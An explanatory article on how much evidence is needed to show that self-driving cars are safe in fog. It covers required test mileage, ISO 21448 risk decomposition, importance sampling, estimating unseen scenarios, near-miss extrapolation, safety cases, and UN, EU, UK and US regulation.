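Waymo's cars had driven about 270 million miles without a human driver by mid-2026. The company has not published how many of those miles were in fog, and its service pauses reduce that number. If the share were 0.5%, a figure used here only for illustration, the cars would have driven 1.35 million miles in fog. If nobody had died in a crash on those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 3 divided by 1.35 million, or about 220 deaths per 100 million miles.

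The US average was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). A record of no deaths in fog would therefore be compatible with both a fleet 200 times as deadly as the average driver and one that never kills anyone.

The fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles in fog without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate in fog is no higher than that average. If 0.5% of its miles are foggy, it would have to drive 54 billion miles in all, about 200 times Waymo's entire record. A higher confidence level would require more miles.

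| Confidence | Foggy miles without a death | Total miles if 0.5% are foggy |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 101 million | 20 billion |
| 95% | 272 million | 54 billion |
| 99% | 419 million | 84 billion |

ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, and Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard's worked example uses 67%. A developer who chooses 67% instead of 95% needs almost two-thirds less test driving, but the car is no safer.

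Even a fleet twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail the 95% test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 272 million miles, with only a 22% chance of none. After a death, the developer can't just extend the test, because that would give a dangerous system another chance to pass by luck. A plan that allowed for one death from the start would need about 431 million foggy miles. The result would also apply only to the software that drove those miles, and companies update their software much more often than a fleet could complete such a test.

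Injury crashes are common enough that a shorter driving record can be useful. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about five in 1.35 million miles. If Waymo's fleet had one over the same distance, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 3.5 per million miles, just below the benchmark. So Waymo may already have driven enough in fog to provide some evidence about injury risk there, though not about the risk of death. The benchmark is an average over all weather, so the comparison would not establish whether the cars are safer than people driving in the same fog.

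### Splitting risk into exposure, failure and severity

A hazardous event that rarely kills anyone happens much more often than a death, so a developer can measure its rate with less driving. ISO 21448's annex converts one rate into the other:

accepted rate of harm = R × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severe harm)

R is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The other factors are the chances that there is something to hit, that nobody regains control in time, and that the resulting harm is severe enough to count.

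Suppose the hazardous behaviour is entering fog too fast to stop within the detection range. Using invented numbers, assume a stopped vehicle lies ahead in 1 of every 1,000 such cases, half of those lead to a crash, and 1 crash in 10 kills someone. One case in 20,000 is then fatal. The car could behave this way about once every 4,500 miles and stay within 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that it stays within that limit would take about 14,000 foggy miles without a single case, instead of 272 million without a death.

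The whole reduction comes from the three probabilities. If fog makes stopped vehicles five times as common as the developer assumed, a car that just met the target would kill five times as many people as the criterion allows. ISO's example assumes the values are known from field data. Putze and colleagues consider this unjustified for automated cars because exposure depends on the system. A car routed mainly onto motorways meets different obstacles from one routed away from them. Severity also depends on the system, since a car that enters fog at 100 km/h will hit a van harder than one that enters at 60 km/h.

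Putze and colleagues also object that the formula follows a single route to harm, when there are usually several. They propose adding up every chain of causes:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

Here T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event and H the harm. In a fog example, the terms might be the chances that the car meets fog, that it fails to slow down, that a van is then in the lane, and that someone gets hurt. The sum is an upper bound because it may count the same crash twice, but this holds only if the engineers have identified every chain that leads to harm. A type of dust storm that nobody listed adds nothing to the total, so its risk stays unmeasured.

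Developers can also separately estimate how often a trigger occurs and how likely the car is to fail when it does. Traffic and weather records might show how often cars come upon stopped vehicles in fog, and the developer could then stage such encounters on a test track. By the rule of three, 300 staged encounters without a failure would put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The chances of error add up, so if each estimate has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, their product has at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

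The 300 encounters have to resemble those on real roads and differ from one another. If the developer drives at the same grey van 300 times in the same artificial fog, the results are closer to one repeated encounter than to 300 independent ones, and a detector that can find that van may still miss a cyclist.

### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues built a model to compare such shortcuts. It follows the standard's logic from a hazardous behaviour to a benchmark, an acceptance criterion, a validation target and a test result. They applied it to automatic emergency braking, where the hazard is braking for no reason. In the standard's example, this must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The distance between such collisions comes from traffic statistics, and the zero-event formula converts it into the required test distance.

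The researchers then examined ten ways to reduce the test distance without losing confidence in the result. For each, they considered whether a developer could calculate the reduction, which assumptions could invalidate it, what research was still missing, and how much access to the software the method required. All ten had serious gaps, none had both wide acceptance and fully worked-out rules, and none could replace road testing entirely. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement. The supplier Continental funded the work, and the negative conclusion is more credible because a supplier has reason to want less test driving.

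Developers can also reduce the required test miles by changing a statistical assumption. In Bayesian testing, the developer starts with a prior, a description of which failure rates seem plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. A prior that treats all rates as equally plausible leads to the rule of three. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to rates near zero and lowers the bound from 3/n to about 1.9/n. That would cut the required foggy miles from 272 million to about 175 million without any new evidence that the car is safe. Betschinske and colleagues recommend using the equal-weight prior until there is an accepted way to justify another.

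A developer could base the prior on an earlier model's record. That is reasonable if the new car is nearly the same, but small changes to software can alter its behaviour considerably. A company that had removed radar could not count miles driven with radar as evidence of how the new car performs in fog.

### Simulating fog more often than it occurs

In simulation, a developer can make rare conditions common and correct for it afterwards, a technique known as importance sampling. Suppose one trip in 1,000 meets dense fog and the car crashes on 1% of those trips. Ordinary simulation would need 100,000 trips to produce one such crash on average. The developer instead puts dense fog in half of the simulated trips and gives each crash in fog a lower weight:

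weight = real frequency / simulated frequency = 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002

In 10,000 simulated trips, 5,000 are foggy and about 50 of those end in a crash. Fog is 500 times as common in the simulation as in real driving, so each crash is weighted by 0.002. Multiplying 50 by 0.002 and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate of 1 crash per 100,000 trips. Simulating fog at its real frequency would take ten times as many trips and produce about one crash to study instead of 50.

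The method needs the real frequency of dense fog on the fleet's routes, and a threefold error in that frequency produces a threefold error in the result. It also needs a simulator in which the car fails as often as it would in real fog. It is doubtful that simulators can do this, given how poorly training on synthetic fog has carried over to real images. Finally, the simulation must include every important condition. If the developer never simulates dust, the estimate will be precise but leave out the risk from dust.

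Test drivers could apply the same idea on real roads by seeking out foggy valleys and weighting the results. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had done this to justify a shorter test. A route has so many features that it is hard to define how often such a route occurs in normal driving, and when a car fails, the road may have had nothing to do with it.

Many companies also replay recorded drives through new software so they don't have to repeat a road test after each update. The recordings are much less useful when the cameras change, because a different resolution or mounting position can affect what the detector finds. A replay can't show what would have happened if the new software had slowed down earlier.

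### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

All of these methods leave out conditions that the developer has never met. Statisticians have a way to estimate how much is missing, which came partly from counting butterflies. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) retells how a naturalist named Corbet returned from trapping in Malaya with 118 species that he had caught only once, 74 that he had caught twice, 44 three times, and so on. He wanted to know how many new species he would find if he trapped for as long again. Good and Toulmin's answer alternates between adding and subtracting:

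118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75

Species caught only once suggest that many others have escaped by chance, while species caught repeatedly suggest that the collection is nearly complete. A related formula, the Good–Turing estimator, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind:

chance of something new ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

*STADS* (2018) estimates residual risk in software testing, where a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs into other software to find faults. In its example, the chance that the next input would make the software do something new was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. Most new behaviour is harmless, so the figure is an upper limit on the chance of discovering a security flaw. A tester can stop when it is low enough.

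A car developer could estimate how often its cars will meet kinds of driving scenarios that testers have never recorded, without guessing what those kinds are. If testers had recorded 10,000 encounters in poor visibility and 40 kinds had appeared only once, about 0.4% of future encounters would be of a kind they had never recorded.

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) sets out the estimator's assumption that observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Test drives easily violate this, because fifty encounters in one fog bank are not independent, and testers can learn little about a Colorado winter from one in California. The estimate also depends on how finely testers sort scenarios. If they record only "fog", they'll soon stop finding anything new, but if they record every combination of fog, lighting and vehicle colour separately, almost every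 encounter will be the first of its kind.

Detection failures can also hide unusual scenarios from developers, because a car can log only the scenarios it recognises, just as Corbet could count only the butterflies he caught. If its cameras miss both the fog and the van, the car may record the drive as an empty road on a dull day. Developers need an independent source, such as a human observer, a better sensor or a weather station, to discover that anything unusual happened.

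### Searching the data for new triggers

Engineers can also search recorded data for signs of an unknown trigger. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2021) models why a lidar system misses objects. Two experts supplied the causes, such as weather, road condition, lighting, reflections and objects partly hidden behind others, and the probabilities came from recorded drives.

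In a second study, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2021), Adee, Gansch and colleagues looked for scenes that the model could not explain well. A statistical test picked out roughly 3% to 4% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to inspect. In one set of 62 scenes, the experts suggested a possible new trigger in 33. Dense traffic was the most convincing suggestion, and adding it to the model cut the number of unexplained scenes by about a quarter.

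This is a practical way to find causes that experts overlooked. However, the data came almost entirely from motorways, and the method can't find a trigger that is absent from the recordings. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to argue that the list is complete. The method also starts from labelled objects, so somebody must already know what the lidar missed.

### Learning from near misses

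Near misses are attractive as evidence because they are far more common than crashes. Suppose a fleet has to brake harder than 3 m/s² in fog 1,000 times per million miles, harder than 4 m/s² 100 times, and harder than 5 m/s² ten times. Each additional 1 m/s² reduces the number tenfold. If the pattern continues, the cars will need more than 8 m/s², about the most that a dry road allows, once per 100 million miles. A developer could make that prediction after a few million miles without having seen a crash.

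Extreme value theory describes which shapes the tail of a distribution can take, which gives a mathematical basis for extrapolating from near-misses to collisions. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and others applied it to recorded human driving. The predicted collision rates agreed with traffic statistics, and the method required much less driving distance than waiting for collisions, but the results varied considerably with the choice of near-miss measure.

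The method assumes that crashes are extreme versions of near misses. This holds when a car detects the vehicle ahead and sometimes brakes a little late, but not when it never detects the vehicle and hits it without braking. Earlier drives would then contain no hard braking to warn the developer, and might even look unusually smooth. Near misses with undetected objects do happen, such as when a pedestrian jumps clear, but developers can measure them only with a sensor that detected what the driving software missed.

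### The heavy-tail objection

Critics of scenario testing argue that rare conditions may be so numerous that together they pose more risk than all the familiar ones, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. If so, developers could fix every problem they found and still leave most of the danger in place.

Suppose ten familiar conditions, such as low sun, each cause one dangerous failure per million miles, and another 100,000 rare conditions each cause one per 10 billion miles. Each group then causes ten failures per million miles in total. In 10 million miles of testing, a fleet has about ten failures from each familiar condition and about 100 from the rare group, nearly all with different causes. If engineers fix every cause they find, they eliminate the familiar group's risk but only about a thousandth of the rare group's. The car still fails about half as often as it did at the start.

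If the rare group contained only 1,000 conditions, each causing one failure per 100 million miles, the same test would find about 95 of them and remove almost a tenth of their risk. The objection therefore depends on how heavy the tail is, which nobody has measured for poor visibility. There are probably many rare combinations, because fog, spray, lamps, road surfaces and the shapes and colours of vehicles can occur together in so many ways. Birkemeyer and colleagues found that none of the automated methods for generating test scenarios covered everything relevant to real roads, with gravel, motorbikes and snow among the missing elements.

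One reply is that a developer can measure the total risk of the tail without identifying everything in it. In the example, the test fleet had about 100 failures whose cause appeared only once in 10 million miles. From this, the Good–Turing formula correctly estimates that conditions not yet seen will cause about ten failures per million miles. The developer would know that the car wasn't ready without being able to list the reasons. This works only if the developer detects the fleet's failures, and a car that drives too fast through an empty fog bank usually leaves no sign that it failed.

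A more promising approach to poor visibility is to use one defence that covers many conditions. A car that slows down whenever it can't confirm that the road is clear doesn't need to identify whether the cause is fog, smoke or steam. Thousands of possible causes then matter only through their effect on how far the car can detect obstacles. This defence will still fail in some rare conditions where the software misjudges visibility, as happened in the Tesla crashes. But testing that one judgement in many conditions is easier than preparing a separate response to each.

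Developers can also restrict where and when the car drives so that it encounters fewer rare conditions, or monitor the fleet for rare problems after release. Monitoring works for moderately rare conditions. It would not work for the 100,000 conditions in the example, because a fleet that drove a billion miles a year would encounter each one about once a decade, and people on the road would bear the risk in the meantime.

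A self-driving car doesn't have to handle every rare condition to be safer than a person, because human drivers face rare conditions too and do badly in some of them, such as thick fog. But people may still do better than software when something is wholly unfamiliar. A driver who has never seen a dust devil can guess that it would be wise to slow down.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

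No single method produces a trustworthy number, so developers increasingly combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) divides a safety case into a goal, an argument and evidence. Developers break the main goal into smaller claims until they can support each one with test results, design documents or past experience. Railways and other industries have used safety cases for much longer than carmakers have.

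A small part of a safety case for fog might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises that its view has shortened | Error counts for the visibility monitor in real fog, dust and glare | Few examples of dust in the test data |
| It slows until it can stop within its detection range | Track tests at measured visibility ranges | Tests with vans but no pedestrians in dark clothing |
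| It finds a safe place if it has to stop | Road tests of pulling over in fog | Tests with one car at a time, when several may need the same street |

A mileage figure would hide all three gaps, but writing the argument down makes such gaps easier to find. The American standard UL 4600 takes this approach for autonomous vehicles. Cieslik and colleagues describe it as based on goals, not tied to any particular technology, and supported by a catalogue of good practice. It also covers safety performance indicators, which are measurements that a company tracks to check whether its claims still hold. For the table above, one indicator might be the share of drives on which a car went too fast to stop within its detection range. Putze and colleagues consider UL 4600 to contain more firm requirements than ISO 21448.

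A safety case can only present evidence that already exists. The company that writes it also wants to sell the car, so it may look harder for supporting evidence than for weaknesses, and a long, well-organised document can make its conclusions seem more certain than they are. An independent assessor can correct for this, but only with access to the data. Cieslik and colleagues found no agreement on which measurements to use or what values would be good enough.

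### What regulators require

Regulators have mostly adopted the safety-case approach. The UN rules for driverless systems adopted in June 2026 rely more on a company's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to Japan's representative in a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A competent driver is a stricter standard than the US average of 1.10 deaths, because that average includes crashes caused by drunk drivers.

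Under this approach, the manufacturer proposes a weather limit, such as a minimum visibility range, and must convince the authority that the car will stay within it. Much will depend on how authorities interpret the rules, and officials were still working on guidance in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists a further draft for a meeting in September.

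The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements. Members of a 1958 agreement will recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China supported the rules under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for this. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes the secretary of the responsible working party, who expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, so they were probably not yet in force in early December 2026. WAM gave a much earlier date, about a month after adoption. The rules don't cover driver assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the rules as a beginning rather than the "definitive validation of this technology".

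An older UN regulation, No 157, covers automated lane keeping and requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. German law gives the standard more weight. According to Putze and colleagues, complying with it is enough to show that a safety assessment reflects the state of the art. Yet a developer can comply without calculating residual risk.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 km/h, that is about 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, half the US average. The limit applies to the average over all conditions, so if 0.5% of a fleet's hours were foggy, its cars could have a death rate in fog 100 times the limit and use up only half of the permitted total.

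Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027, so its detailed rules were still to come in late 2026.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government does not approve driving software before sale. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall afterwards, as it may do with Tesla. States control permits for driverless fleets. When California first allowed their deployment in 2018, it required companies to list the conditions, such as fog, snow and wet roads, in which their cars could not drive reliably. A company that lists "dense fog" still has to choose the visibility range at which fog counts as dense.
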